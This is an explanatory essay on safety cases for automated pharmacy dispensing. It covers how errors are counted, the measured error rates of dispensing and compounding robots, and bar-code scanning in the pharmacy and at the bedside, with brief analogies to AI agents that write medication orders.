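# Safety cases for automated pharmacy dispensing and what they imply for AI agents

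## How hospital dispensing works and what a safety case is

Automated dispensing is the use of machines to store, pick, package and check medicines between the prescriber's order and the patient. Over several decades, hospitals have installed robots in the central pharmacy, computer-controlled drug cupboards on the wards and bar-code scanners at the bedside, and researchers have measured how often the wrong drug still gets past them. A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Pharmacy machines are good subjects for a safety case because both their checks and their failures are documented. This evidence is also relevant to a newer kind of system, the AI agent, which is a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text) that acts through software tools, for example by placing an order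 or changing a record.

### One dose, from order to bedside

Suppose a doctor decides that a patient on a heart ward needs 0.5 mg of bumetanide, a drug that makes the kidneys pass more water. The pharmacy stocks it as 1 mg tablets. PSNet's *Medication Errors and Adverse Drug Events* (2019), a primer from the patient-safety site of a US government health agency, divides the process from that decision to the patient receiving the drug into four steps, which are ordering, transcribing, dispensing and administration. An error can occur at any of them.

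At the ordering step, the doctor chooses the drug, the dose, how often the patient takes it and for how long. She may click on the wrong name in a list, or choose a dose that suits most patients but not this one. Software provides the first check. A decision-support program linked to the patient's record can flag a known allergy, an interaction with another drug or an inappropriate dose (Pharmacy Times, *The Precision Prescription*, 2026).

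In a hospital that works on paper, somebody then has to read the order and copy it out. Electronic records have removed much of this copying, but a copying mistake can still get past several later checks. Pennsylvania Patient Safety Advisory's *Medication Errors Occurring with the Use of Bar-Code Administration Technology* (2008), a collection of cases that hospitals reported to the state, describes an order for lamotrigine, an epilepsy drug, that the pharmacy entered as lamivudine, an HIV drug, at the same strength. A nurse confirmed the entry. The ward's drug cupboard and bar-code scanner then correctly accepted lamivudine, because it matched the order in the system. A doctor eventually noticed the mistake while reading the medication list.

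The pharmacist's review comes next. Nurses and pharmacists learn the "five rights": right patient, drug, dose, time and route. PSNet's *Pharmacist's Role in Medication Safety* (2019) points out that these depend on the patient, so the pharmacist has to weigh the order against age, weight, allergies, other medicines, and kidney and liver function. Most later checks compare the item in hand with the order, whereas the pharmacist checks whether the order suits the patient. But a pharmacist doesn't review every order before it is released. *ASHP National Survey of Pharmacy Practice in Hospital Settings* (Schneider, Pedersen and colleagues, 2024) found that 73.4% of responding US hospitals used autoverification, which lets software release certain orders without waiting for a pharmacist. Only about one in five of the hospitals approached replied, so the survey's percentages are approximate.

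A person or machine then picks the tablets. *A systematic review of the nature of dispensing errors in hospital pharmacies* (Aldhwaihi, Schifano and colleagues, 2016) covered 15 studies from four countries and found that pharmacies repeatedly dispensed the wrong drug, strength or form (a capsule instead of a liquid, for example). The usual causes were heavy workload, low staffing, and drugs with similar names or packaging. Most of the errors were minor. In one case, a pharmacy dispensed a 240 mg dose of verapamil, a heart drug, for an 86-year-old woman whose doctor had ordered 40 mg. Traditionally, a pharmacist does a final accuracy check before the medicine leaves the room. In the American survey, 73.6% of hospitals also scanned a code on the dose at this point.

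A dispensing robot stores medicines in the pharmacy and picks or packages them to fill electronic orders. Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospital pharmacies*, which gives more detail from the same survey, reports that only 6.5% of hospitals have robots that dispense single doses. A robot that works from bar codes does not confuse two drugs because their names sound alike. But if a technician loads the wrong strength of a drug, the robot will supply it every time until somebody notices.

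Drugs that go into a vein need mixing as well as picking. A sterile compounding robot measures and combines the ingredients of an injection or infusion under clean conditions, and 2.9% of the surveyed hospitals had one. In 53.6%, people did the mixing and scanned a bar code on each ingredient; 7.7% weighed the product to confirm the amount, and about a third used no technology for the task. ISMP's *Guidelines for Sterile Compounding and the Safe Use of Sterile Compounding Technology* (2022), from an American institute that studies medication errors, favour bar codes and robotic image recognition as checks because clear liquids in syringes look much alike.

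Hospitals usually supply wards through dispensing cabinets, which are computer-controlled drug cupboards from which nurses take doses. Cabinets were the main route for regular doses in 86.1% of the surveyed hospitals, so the bumetanide in the example is probably on the ward before the doctor orders it. The person who restocks the cabinet can put a drug in the wrong place, and the nurse can take out the wrong item or the wrong number of tablets. Cabinets also have an override that allows the check to be skipped in emergencies. *Nexus of Quality Use of Medicines, Pharmacists' Activities, and the Emergency Department* describes the evidence on such systems as contradictory, since they can introduce selection errors and override errors.

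At the bedside, the nurse uses a bar-code scanner, a hand-held reader connected to the patient's medication record. *Efficiency and Usability of a Near Field Communication-Enabled Tablet for Medication Administration* describes a hospital where the nurse scans the drug, then the patient's wristband, then her own badge to record the dose. If the drug and patient do not match, the software warns her. In the systems behind the Pennsylvania reports, nurses could override the warning, sometimes with a single key press. Scanning also misses some errors. In one of those reports, which involves the same dose as this example, a nurse scanned a 1 mg bumetanide tablet, forgot to break it in half, and gave the patient twice what the doctor had ordered.

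If a nurse makes a mistake when giving a drug, only the patient is left to catch it. In a 1995 study cited by the Pennsylvania Patient Safety Advisory, 39% of errors arose in prescribing, 12% in transcription, 11% in dispensing and 38% in administration. Staff intercepted close to half of the prescribing errors but only 2% of the administration errors. These figures predate the spread of bedside scanning, so the 2% can't be used as an estimate for a modern ward. But even with scanning, more people have a chance to catch a mistake made early in the process, which is one cause of the imbalance.

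### How researchers count errors

A dispensing error is a mismatch between what the doctor ordered and what the pharmacy supplied. Some studies separate the errors that staff catch before the medicine leaves the pharmacy from those they don't, and six of the 15 studies that Aldhwaihi and colleagues reviewed did not define the term.

A potential adverse drug event is an error that could have harmed the patient, whether or not it did. Some sources, such as PSNet, use the term only for errors that could have caused harm but didn't. PSNet's example is a patient who receives the wrong dose of heparin, a blood thinner that can cause bleeding if the dose is too high, but suffers no harm.

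"Near miss" is used even more loosely. PSNet's *Adverse Events, Near Misses, and Errors* (2019) defines it as an error that the patient escaped harm from through early detection or luck, as when a nurse hands a man his roommate's pills and he notices. Pharmacy studies tend to use it for an error that staff caught inside the pharmacy. The harmless heparin overdose is therefore a near miss only in the first sense, because pharmacy staff did not catch it.

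The method of counting errors matters more than the terms used for them. *Drug Administration Errors in Hospital Inpatients* explains that in direct observation, an observer follows a nurse on her round, notes every dose she gives and then compares the notes with the prescriptions. Voluntary reporting relies on staff to file incident reports, so it misses any mistake they don't know about.

*What are incident reports telling us?* (Westbrook, Li and colleagues, 2015) compared medication errors with incident reports at two teaching hospitals in Sydney. The researchers watched 180 nurses give 7,451 doses and found at least one error in 2,043 of them, or 27.4%. Staff had filed no incident reports on these errors. The researchers also audited patient records for prescribing errors. Of 539 that were likely to lead to harm, staff noticed 118 and reported about seven, so most went unreported because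 staff had not noticed them. The hospital with more incident reports had the lower error rate at audit, so ranking the two by reports would have put them in the wrong order. *Paediatric medication incident reporting* (Li, Badgery-Parker, Merchant and colleagues, 2024) found similar results at two children's hospitals, where staff filed 36 reports for 11,302 prescribing errors and none for 2,883 administration errors.

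Lack of time, fear of punishment and the sense that reporting achieves nothing keep staff from reporting errors they notice, according to the Institute of Medicine's *Preventing Medication Errors* (2007). It also describes a study of 617 adverse drug events, cases in which a medicine harmed a patient. Chart review found 65% of them, monitoring software 45%, and voluntary reports 4%. Chart review and software had only 12% of the events in common, so the methods also differ in which events they find. *Systematic review of medication safety assessment methods*, which compared the methods across 28 studies, ranked incident reports last for the number of problems found but generally ahead on specificity, meaning fewer false alarms.

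Published error rates vary with the method used to detect errors. In the review by Aldhwaihi and colleagues, studies that used observation found dispensing errors in 0.79% to 33.5% of items, while studies that used incident reports found them in 0.0147% to 0.13%. This gap does not show that the second group of pharmacies was hundreds of times safer.

The range is even wider because studies define errors differently. In one Brazilian hospital, observers counted 1,611 errors in 4,837 items, about a third, but 1,396 of these were medicines dispensed without the described pharmaceutical form. Without that category, the rate drops to about 4%. An observation study of 36 American facilities found errors in almost 20% of doses given at the bedside, or about 11% excluding doses that nurses gave at the wrong time. The true rates may be higher, because 26 of the facilities selected for the study declined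 to take part, and several of those that gave a reason were worried about scoring badly. Studies also divide errors by different totals, such as doses, orders, admissions or days in hospital.

A rate therefore means little without its method, definition and denominator. Two rates are comparable when all three match, as they can when one team watches the same pharmacy before and after it installs a machine. If incident reports fall after a hospital buys a robot, the robot may have prevented errors, or staff may have stopped noticing or reporting them.

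### The parts of a safety case

Figures like these become useful when somebody attaches them to a definite statement about safety, and a safety case is a way of doing that. (Some regulators require one by law.) It has a claim, which states what is safe, for what use and where; an argument, which gives the reasons for believing the claim; and evidence, the tests, measurements and records on which the argument rests. It should also deal with its defeaters. A defeater is a reason to doubt a claim in the case, which the case must answer or admit. A very small safety case for a bedside scanner might run as follows:

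- Claim: on this ward, bedside scanning keeps wrong-drug errors acceptably rare.
- Argument: the scanner compares the code on each dose with the patient's current orders and warns the nurse of a mismatch before she gives the drug.
- Evidence: when observers watched nurses at a Pennsylvania hospital, accuracy was 86.5% before scanning and 97% after it.
- Defeater: the scanner reads the label, so a correct label on the wrong medicine will pass.

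The Pennsylvania Patient Safety Advisory describes a real case of this defeater. A patient was due to have hydrogen peroxide applied to her face, and the pharmacy sent a bottle with the correct label for that order stuck partly over the manufacturer's label, which said magnesium citrate, a laxative. Scanning would not have raised an alarm. The ward could answer the defeater by having the pharmacy scan the manufacturer's code before attaching its own label, and by showing that staff do this. Or it could admit the gap and argue that such mix-ups are rare enough to accept.

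The evidence line is also weaker than it looks, because the claim is about wrong drugs on this ward and the figures cover general accuracy at a different hospital. An assessor would be right to raise this as a second defeater, and the ward could answer it only by sending out its own observers.

Safety cases for AI have the same structure. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) divides them into claims, arguments and evidence, where the evidence ranges from behavioural tests and user studies to explanations of a model's inner mechanism. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) includes a table of defeaters for a worked example, with a status and a severity for each. It treats an open defeater as a place where the case needs more evidence or argument, not as a sign that the case will fail. An exception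 is the possibility that continued use of an AI agent will change employees' behaviour in ways nobody can foresee, which the table lists as open, high in severity and impossible to resolve with better evidence. Pharmacists know a version of this worry as automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without examining it enough.

### From carrying out an order to writing one

An agent that handles prescription renewals might receive a message from a patient who has nearly run out of her blood-pressure tablets. The agent looks up her record, finds the last prescription, drafts a renewal and sends it to the pharmacy. Her treatment doesn't change until the agent sends the renewal. Sending it is a consequential action, one that changes something outside the agent in a way that could harm a person or be hard to undo. Whether an action is consequential depends on the surrounding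 system as much as on the agent. Drafting a renewal, for example, would also be consequential if unsigned drafts went out automatically after an hour instead of waiting for a doctor's signature.

A dispensing robot's actions are also consequential, since a patient may swallow what it picks. But the robot fills an order that somebody else has written, so a person or a scanner can check the result against that order. The agent writes the order itself. If it renews a drug that the doctor stopped last month, the robot will pick the right tablets for that order, the code on the box will match, and the tablets will pass the final accuracy check, just as the lamivudine passed the scan. A pharmacist who reviews the order against the patient's history might catch the mistake, if the software has not already released the order.

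A dispensing robot carries out an order, while an AI agent also decides what to do. Which of the pharmacy's checks still work when the machine makes that decision, and under what conditions?

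## Dispensing robots and their measured error rates

Dispensing robots come in two main designs. A picking robot stores and fetches manufacturers' sealed packs. A unit-dose robot packs medicines into single doses and assembles each patient's daily supply. Both are very accurate at the step they perform, and hospitals that install them usually report fewer errors. The size of the reduction is harder to determine because hospitals tend to change several other things at the same time, and some of the remaining mistakes begin with the people who load the machine.

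### How a robot identifies and releases a drug

*Integrated electronic prescribing and robotic dispensing* (Beard and Smith, 2013) describes a picking robot at a 1,000-bed English hospital. Staff feed delivered packs into an automatic loader. The robot reads the manufacturer's bar code on each pack, stores the pack wherever there is room and records its position. When a doctor prescribes a drug on the computer and a pharmacist approves the order, software looks up the robot's code for that product. A picking head fetches a matching pack, and the machine sticks on a label printed from the doctor's order. Nobody has to retype the order, which prevents copying errors. *Robotic Pharmacy Implementation and Outcomes in Saudi Arabia* (Momattin, Arafa and colleagues, 2021) describes a private hospital in Dammam where a conveyor belt and a spiral chute then carry the packs to the pharmacist's desk.

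Much of robotic dispensing still depends on people. Someone has to link each drug in the prescribing system to the robot's code for it, and a mistake would send the wrong product on every order for that drug. *Replacing automated medication dispensing machines* (The Pharmaceutical Journal, 2024) reports that when Medway, an English hospital trust, replaced its 14-year-old robot, a small team entered all the drug details by hand and loaded 20,000 packs in a week. Part-used packs, round tubs and very small boxes do not go into Beard and Smith's robot, so staff pick them from ordinary shelves.

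*Effect of automated drug distribution systems on medication error rates* (Cousein, Mareville and colleagues, 2014) describes a unit-dose robot at a general hospital in Valenciennes, France. The robot seals each dose, such as a tablet, half a tablet or a vial, in a small bag marked with the drug's name, strength, batch and expiry date. When an order comes in, it collects the patient's bags for the day and attaches them to a ring, sorted by when the nurse will give them. Technicians check the rings, add refrigerated and bulky items, and fill the patient's drawer. Once a tablet has left the manufacturer's pack, the accuracy of its label depends on what somebody loaded into the machine and how they recorded it.

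### Error rates with and without the robot

Robots make picking errors rare, but their effect on total dispensing errors is less certain because many of those errors have nothing to do with picking. Hill and White, in *Impact of technology interventions on technology sensitive dispensing errors* (2023), examined 2,461 items that the Royal Cornwall Hospital dispensed over four days in 2021. Staff at the final check found errors in 2.64% of them. The error rate was not significantly lower for robot-picked items than for hand-picked ones, because about two-thirds of the errors were on the labels. The rate of errors that robotic picking could have prevented was 0.86% for hand-picked items and 0.05% for robot-picked ones. Even this comparison somewhat overstates the robot's advantage if people handle the split packs, as in Beard and Smith's hospital, because split packs had errors in 4.37% of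 cases, against 1.14% for original packs.

Most other studies compare one pharmacy before and after it automated. The best-known British figure dates from 2002, when early users of a picking robot reported that errors had fallen from 19 to 7 per 100,000 items. The Pharmaceutical Journal repeats the figure without explaining how the users counted errors. They were probably counting incident reports, because their starting rate of 0.019% is near the bottom of the range that Aldhwaihi and colleagues found for incident reports and far below any rate they found for observation.

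*The Introduction of Robotics to an Outpatient Dispensing and Medication Management Process* (Al Nemari and Waterson, 2022) reports a larger drop at an outpatient pharmacy in Riyadh, where two robots supply nine dispensing desks. Errors fell from 1.00% of dispensed medications in the year before automation to 0.24% in the year after. These figures also come from an incident reporting system, and one of the two authors works for Becton Dickinson, which makes pharmacy robots. The risk score for a patient receiving the wrong medicine also fell, from 126 to 24. The team calculated this score by multiplying ratings for severity, probability and difficulty of detection, so part of the fall reflects their judgement that errors had become easier to detect.

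Takase, Masumoto and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the safety and efficiency of robotic dispensing systems*, report much clearer counts from a hospital in Kobe, Japan. The hospital's machine is only partly a robot. It brings the right storage bin to a slot, a person takes out the quantity shown on a screen, and a camera or scale confirms the amount. Pharmacists caught 324 errors in 158,548 medication orders before the hospital introduced the machine (0.204%) and 50 in 114,111 afterwards (0.044%). Known errors that left the pharmacy fell from 24 to 2. Among the errors caught inside, wrong strengths fell from 83 to none and wrong drugs from 39 to one, while wrong quantities fell less sharply, from 170 to 32. But the hospital introduced a robot for powdered medicines and hand-held bar-code readers at the same time, and the study cannot separate the effects of the three.

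*Robotic dispensing improves patient safety, inventory management, and staff satisfaction* (Rodriguez-Gonzalez, Herranz-Alonso and Escudero-Vilaplana, 2019) found fewer dispensing errors after a Spanish hospital automated its outpatient service. Reported errors did not fall at another Spanish outpatient service, in Jaén, where a hospital sends medicines to community pharmacies for patients to collect. *Impact of robotic dispensing systems on medication errors in telepharmacy procedure* (Cao Viña, Sanchez Ruiz and colleagues) counted 13 in the five months before the robot and 14 in the five months after. Wrong medicines fell from seven to one, but missing medicines rose from two to ten. The counts are small, and patients made most of the reports. Patients notice a missing box more easily than a wrong strength, so the rise in missing medicines may be a more reliable finding than the fall in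 wrong ones.

*Automation of a tertiary hospital pharmacy drug dispensing system* (Bagattini, Borges and colleagues, 2022) compared Hospital Sírio-Libanês, a private hospital in Brazil, before it had dispensing robots (2013) and after (2017). The risk of a dispensing error was 16% lower with the robots (relative risk 0.84, 95% confidence interval 0.70 to 0.99), but the data are compatible with a reduction of anywhere from 1% to 30%. The total number of medication errors, including those made outside the pharmacy, did not change, and deliveries took longer.

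A robot with no detected errors can still have only a small effect on a pharmacy's overall error rate. *Evaluating the impact of an automated drug retrieval cabinet* (Lin, Gamble and colleagues, 2024) followed a large American hospital pharmacy through three phases between August 2021 and October 2022. At first, staff filled urgent doses and cabinet stock from shelves while an older robot filled the patients' carts. The hospital then added a Carousel, a machine that brings stored drugs to the technician, and finally replaced the old robot with the XR2. The XR2 took over nearly 71% of the work and had a dispensing error rate of 0%. The overall rate of errors that staff caught before medicines left the pharmacy was 0.5% in the first two phases and 0.41% in the third. If those figures share a denominator, the 29% of work left to people and the Carousel had an error rate of about 1.4%.

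Some researchers have measured errors at the bedside. In Valenciennes, Cousein and colleagues watched nurses on a ward for older patients and found errors in 10.6% of doses before the unit-dose robot and 5.0% after it. Wrong-drug errors fell from 18 to one. Omitted doses barely changed, from 34 to 32, partly because doctors sometimes ordered a new drug after the pharmacy had prepared the day's medicines, and nobody fetched it. Jessurun, Hunfeld and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of automated unit dose dispensing with barcode scanning*, used the same method on six wards in Rotterdam. Errors fell from 291 in 1,490 doses (19.5%) to 258 in 1,630 (15.8%), and potentially harmful errors fell from 44 to five.

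### What these comparisons cannot show

None of these before-and-after studies had a control group, such as a similar ward or pharmacy without a robot, so other changes between the two measurements may account for some of the difference. In Valenciennes, doctors also moved from paper to electronic orders, and nurses stopped copying prescriptions by hand. The Rotterdam hospital introduced bedside scanning with its robot (although nurses scanned only 55.9% of the drugs), so it is impossible to tell how much each contributed to the improvement.

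Timing can also mislead. In Dammam, reported errors were rising before the robots arrived. A hospital that buys a robot after an unusually bad year may see errors fall the next year even if the robot has no effect. A robot can also change how many errors people notice. Beard and Smith's hospital stopped requiring two dispensing checks once its robot was running, because it judged that the electronic links made them unnecessary. Beard and Smith found no errors in the robot's output of about 800,000 items a year, but fewer people were now looking for them.

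*Assessing the Effectiveness of Interventions Implemented by Nurses* describes a French study in which only one of two intensive care units received a dispensing cabinet. That unit's error rate fell from 20.4% to 13.5%, while the other unit's fell from 19.3% to 18.6%. Subtracting the second drop from the first leaves about 6.2 percentage points as the cabinet's likely effect. This comparison accounts for a general improvement across the hospital, but something else could still have changed in only one of the units. *Benefits and challenges associated with implementation and ongoing use*, a 2025 review, includes a controlled study by Risør and colleagues on Danish haematology wards. It found fewer administration errors with automation, but that system combined automated dispensing with bedside scanning.

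Newer research has not filled this gap in the evidence. Shbaily, Dighriri and colleagues (2025), in *Effectiveness of Pharmacy Automation Systems Versus Traditional Systems in Hospital Settings*, combined 32 studies into an average effect size of 0.505, which they call moderately positive. The studies cover robots, cabinets, electronic prescribing and the cost of sharing expensive vials, and one concerns medication reviews for patients of Dutch community pharmacies. A hospital cannot use an average over such different things to predict how many errors a particular robot will prevent. Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Implementation of Medication-Related Technology and Its Impact on Pharmacy Workflow*, again used a before-and-after design to study cabinets, bar codes and a "smart" dispensing counter at a 2,202-bed hospital in Taiwan.

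### No errors in 350,000 doses

In 2011 UCSF, a university medical center in San Francisco, announced that its new robotic pharmacy had prepared 350,000 doses without an error. The robot's true error rate could still be above zero. Statisticians bound it with the "rule of three", which puts the 95% upper bound on the true rate at about 3/n after n trials with no events.

The rule assumes that each dose has the same small probability p of an error, independently of the others. The chance of n doses without an error is then (1 − p)^n, which is close to e^(−np). The upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%, which happens when np equals the natural logarithm of 20, or about 3.0. For UCSF, 3 divided by 350,000 gives an upper bound of roughly 9 errors per million doses, or one in 117,000.

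This is still a good result, because at the early British robot's rate of 7 errors per 100,000 items, 350,000 doses would include about 25 errors. Smaller samples are much weaker evidence. The Dammam pharmacy reached its target of zero reported errors while filling an average of 13,588 prescriptions a month, but one error-free month of that size is compatible with a true error rate of one in 4,500.

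The calculation assumes that someone would have noticed any error. UCSF did not explain in its announcement how it looked for errors, and its nurses had not yet begun to scan doses at the bedside. If staff notice only half the errors, the upper bound doubles to about 17 per million. The figure also covers only the robot's preparation of doses, not wrong orders like the one that led to UCSF's 2013 overdose.

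The assumption that errors are independent is the weaker one, because a robot with the wrong tablets in a container repeats the mistake with each dose from it. For loading mistakes, the number of loadings therefore matters more than the number of doses. If staff load 500 tablets at a time, for example, 350,000 doses come from only 700 loadings. Even if none of those loadings involved a mistake, the true rate of loading mistakes could still be one in 233. A safety case that cites a long run of correct doses should also state how many loadings those doses came from.

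### Wrong stock in the right container

Loading mistakes are a particular danger in robots that count loose tablets into bottles. Each drug has its own container, or cell, which staff refill from the manufacturer's bottles. The software commonly prompts staff to scan a bar code, but often on only one bottle per refill. If the robot needs 500 tablets and the drug comes in bottles of 100, a worker can scan one bottle and pour in four more without scanning them.

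The Institute for Safe Medication Practices' *Safeguarding the filling process using automated dispensing technology* (2024) describes two such mistakes. In one pharmacy, somebody found paroxetine, an antidepressant, mixed in with prescribed promethazine, an antihistamine. Staff had recently moved the shelves closer together to make room for new equipment. The two drugs stood side by side in similar bottles, and a worker refilling the promethazine cell had picked up some of each. The refill had happened about a month earlier, so the pharmacy had to contact every patient who might have received the wrong tablets.

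In the other pharmacy, a worker took two 500-tablet bottles from a shelf to refill the cell for trazodone, an antidepressant. One of them contained topiramate, an epilepsy drug from the same manufacturer with a nearly identical bottle and tablets. A pharmacist checking a trazodone prescription noticed two kinds of tablet in the vial before any patient received them. If the vial had contained only topiramate, the error would have been much harder to spot because she would have had no trazodone tablets beside it for comparison, and a scan of the vial's label would have confirmed trazodone.

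The institute recommends scanning every stock bottle, using only unopened ones and finishing one cell before starting the next. It also recommends that managers watch staff at work, since a worker can scan the same bottle twice instead of scanning each one, and software that only counts scans would not detect this. Scanning every bottle is a stronger check if each bottle has its own serial number and the software rejects repeats. Robots that pick whole packs avoid much of the problem because they read the code on each pack and leave the pack sealed.

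Such workarounds may become more common after automation. Momattin and colleagues cite a study of a community hospital where workarounds rose from 10% to 36% when it introduced robots. Staff under pressure to keep a machine full have a reason to save time when loading it, and one loading mistake can affect many patients.

### Mixing robots that weigh the dose

For intravenous drugs, hospitals can instead check the dose by weight, since nobody can see how much drug a bag of clear liquid contains. A mixing robot identifies the vial, draws up the drug and injects it into the infusion bag, weighing as it goes. It divides the added weight by the drug's density to get the volume. If a drug weighs 1.05 grams per millilitre and the bag gains 16.8 grams, the bag has received 16 millilitres. The software then compares this volume with the order. Because the check uses the liquid's measured weight,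 it can detect an underfilled bag even if the label states the full dose.

*Performance evaluation of the compounding robot, APOTECAchemo, for injectable anticancer drugs* (Iwamoto, Morikawa and colleagues, 2017) compares one of these robots with four pharmacists at Mie University Hospital in Japan. The robot prepared 20 bags of fluorouracil and 20 of cyclophosphamide, two cancer drugs, and the pharmacists together prepared the same number by hand. The robot's doses were off by an average of 0.83% for fluorouracil and 0.52% for cyclophosphamide, and the pharmacists' by 1.20% and 1.70%. Only the difference for cyclophosphamide was statistically significant. In routine use between January and August 2015, the robot made 3,192 preparations of 34 drugs, and in the median month 0.7% of them were off by more than 5%. The robot's doses tended to be slightly low, probably because a little drug stays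 in the syringe. One author works for the manufacturer.

Other mixing robots have done worse. Shin, Koo and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of Robotic Systems on Cytotoxic Drug Preparation*, reviewed 14 studies and found failure rates from 0.9% to 16.75% where the tolerance was 5%. In a direct comparison, 12.5% of manual preparations failed, compared with 0.9% of robotic ones. Shbaily and colleagues cite an American cancer center where 85 of a robot's 7,384 doses (1.2%) fell outside a tighter limit of 4%.

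Weighing also catches errors when people do the mixing. *Evaluating An Automated Compounding Workflow Software for Safety and Efficiency* describes a 2016 study of software that guided staff through each step and checked the weights. In 11,874 preparations, it caught 797 deviations, or about one per 15 preparations, while staff could still correct the dose before injecting the drug into the bag. The final weighing found no deviations. The system also detected 52 cases of the wrong diluent (the liquid used to dissolve or dilute a drug), compared with one under the previous method. If a hospital had counted only detected errors, the new software would have seemed to make mixing more dangerous.

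Some of this software uses the scale as an interlock, a mechanism that blocks a step until a fixed condition is met. *Improving the Efficiency of the Intravenous Medicine Preparation Pathway*, a 2026 study at Watford General Hospital in England, describes a system that imposes "hard stops" when it detects a deviation, so a worker has to deal with the discrepancy before continuing.

A scale measures how much liquid is in the bag but is much less useful for checking which drug the liquid contains. Many injectable drugs are watery solutions of similar density, so the right volume of the wrong drug can fall within a 5% tolerance. The robot's calculation also depends partly on the label, because it uses the density listed for the drug it has identified, usually from a bar code or an image of the vial. *Pharmaceutical Compounding as a Pillar of Personalized Oncology*, a 2026 review, reports that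 some robots now add spectroscopy, which examines how a liquid interacts with light and can help identify the drug.

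## Bar-code scanning in the pharmacy and at the bedside

A scale can't tell one clear liquid from another, so hospitals mostly rely on bar codes to identify drugs. Observers have found far fewer errors after hospitals introduced scanning, both in the pharmacy and on the wards. How much a hospital gains depends on whether staff scan every dose, what the software does when the codes don't match, and whether the code a nurse scans is actually on the patient's wrist.

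### What the software compares

The bar code on a medicine identifies the product, including its strength and form. In the pharmacy, a technician takes a package from the shelf and scans it, and the software compares the product with the order she is filling, which may be one patient's prescription or a request to restock a ward's dispensing cabinet.

Scanning at the bedside involves more comparisons than scanning in the pharmacy. The nurse scans the patient's wristband to identify the patient's record, then scans the package. The software searches that record for a current order for the same drug, dose and route, due at about that time. If it finds one, most systems record the dose automatically.

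If the scan doesn't match the patient's order, some systems only warn the nurse, while others block her from continuing until she resolves the problem, which makes the scan an interlock. With a warning, the nurse still decides, and Pennsylvania Patient Safety Advisory collected cases that show how that can go wrong. One pharmacy sent chlordiazepoxide, a sedative, instead of chlorpromazine, an antipsychotic. The scanner displayed a wrong-drug warning, but the nurse misread the similar name as correct and overrode it, although scanning is meant to catch such mistakes. Another nurse went into the wrong room, scanned the drugs and the patient, and did not look at the screen, which showed that this was the wrong patient. The patient received three incorrect drugs.

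Even a hard stop at the bedside can't prevent a nurse from giving a drug she already has in her hand. It can only block her from recording the dose. An interlock is stronger when it controls something required for the next step, such as the lock on a cabinet drawer or, for an AI agent, the connection through which it sends an order. Hospitals also need a way to override an interlock in emergencies, but in 2017 a nurse at Vanderbilt used an override to obtain the drug that killed a patient.

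### Three ways of scanning in one pharmacy

The most informative study of pharmacy scanning, *Medication Dispensing Errors and Potential Adverse Drug Events* (Poon, Cina and colleagues, 2006), took place at a 735-bed American teaching hospital that dispensed about 5.9 million doses a year. A research pharmacist inspected doses that had already passed the pharmacy's own final check. The team examined 115,164 doses in 2003, before the pharmacy introduced bar codes, and 253,984 in 2004, afterwards. Doctors then judged which errors could have harmed a patient.

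The researchers separately counted "target errors", which a scan ought to catch: a wrong drug, strength or form, or an expired medicine. These fell from 0.37% of doses to 0.06%. Dispensing errors of all kinds fell by a much smaller proportion, from 0.88% to 0.57%, because the scan did not check the number of doses or the extra warning labels that some drugs need.

The pharmacy used scanning in three different ways, depending on the type of stock, and the results differed sharply.

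| Stock | Storing and fetching | Scan when filling the order | Target errors | Target errors that could cause harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less common drugs, sent as a two-day supply for each patient | By hand, with no scan at stocking | Every dose | Down 96% | Down 97% |
| Common drugs, kept in a carousel | Staff scanned one dose per batch at stocking, and the machine directed them to the right compartment | One dose per batch | Down 93% | Down 86% |
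| Common drugs that were bulky or needed refrigeration | By hand, with no scan at stocking | One dose per batch | Down 60% | Up 2.4-fold, from 0.068% to 0.16% |

(The paper's abstract implies that staff also scanned every dose from the carousel, but the full text describes one scan per batch.)

A batch here means several doses of one drug going to the same place. Suppose a technician picks up ten vials of heparin for a ward cabinet, and two are a different strength that somebody put on the wrong shelf. Scanning one vial at random gives her a one in five chance of finding the mistake, whereas she will find it if she scans all ten. The carousel also relied on one scan per batch, but machine-directed retrieval and a scan at stocking made a mixed batch less likely. The bulky and refrigerated drugs had neither protection.

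Poon and colleagues found two further problems with this stock. When a code was hard to scan, some technicians cut and pasted the number into the computer instead. Others carried drugs for more than one order at a time and mixed them up after scanning. The hospital disabled cut-and-paste, limited technicians to one order per trip and began working with the software vendor to require a scan of every dose.

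Errors fell by 60%, but potentially harmful ones more than doubled. This may be partly because the error count included expired medicines, which the researchers did not class as potentially harmful and which disappeared across the pharmacy. Meanwhile, new wrong-drug and wrong-strength errors appeared among the bulky and refrigerated drugs. All 13 life-threatening target errors found after the change involved intravenous drugs from this stock, such as heparin and dobutamine, which strengthens the heartbeat. Poon and colleagues saw this as a danger of relying too heavily on the technology.

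The increase is less certain than its p-value of 0.014 suggests. The statistical test treats doses as independent, but one bad batch can contain several wrong vials, so a few batches could account for much of the increase. The study also compared the pharmacy before and after it redesigned its whole storage system, and only on weekday day shifts. The advantage of scanning every dose is more certain, because both the figures and the way the check works support it.

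### Error rates at the bedside

In 2005 the group studied bedside scanning at the same hospital, and *Effect of bar-code technology on the safety of medication administration* (Poon, Keohane and colleagues, 2010) reports the results. The researchers observed 14,041 doses and reviewed 3,082 order transcriptions, on wards with and without a system that combined scanning with an electronic medication record. Research nurses shadowed the staff, stepped in if they saw a mistake coming, and later compared their notes with the doctors' orders.

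The observers found 776 errors, not counting doses given early or late, in 6,723 doses without the system (11.5%) and 495 in 7,318 with it (6.8%). Potential adverse drug events from these errors fell from 3.1% of doses to 1.6%. Transcription errors fell from 6.1% of orders to none.

Some of the improvement came from the electronic record rather than the scanner. Transcription errors disappeared because the electronic record replaced a paper one that staff had copied out by hand. *Bar Code Medication Administration Technology* (Shah, Lo and colleagues, 2016), a systematic review, breaks down the other errors. Mistakes in documenting a dose fell from 2.9% to 0.6%. This accounted for about half of the total improvement, and an electronic record would probably prevent many of these mistakes without a scanner. Wrong-drug errors fell from 1.0% to 0.4% and wrong-dose errors from 2.0% to 1.1%. The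 fall in potentially life-threatening errors was not statistically significant.

Wang (2011) points out in *Use of Bar-Code Technology to Reduce Drug Administration Errors* that nurses on the wards with the system also gave 20% of doses without scanning them. If scanning stopped every wrong drug, and the unscanned doses were no riskier than the rest, wrong-drug errors should have fallen by 80%, to about 0.2%, but they fell by only 57%. Either nurses skipped the scan on riskier doses, or some wrong drugs reached patients despite being scanned.

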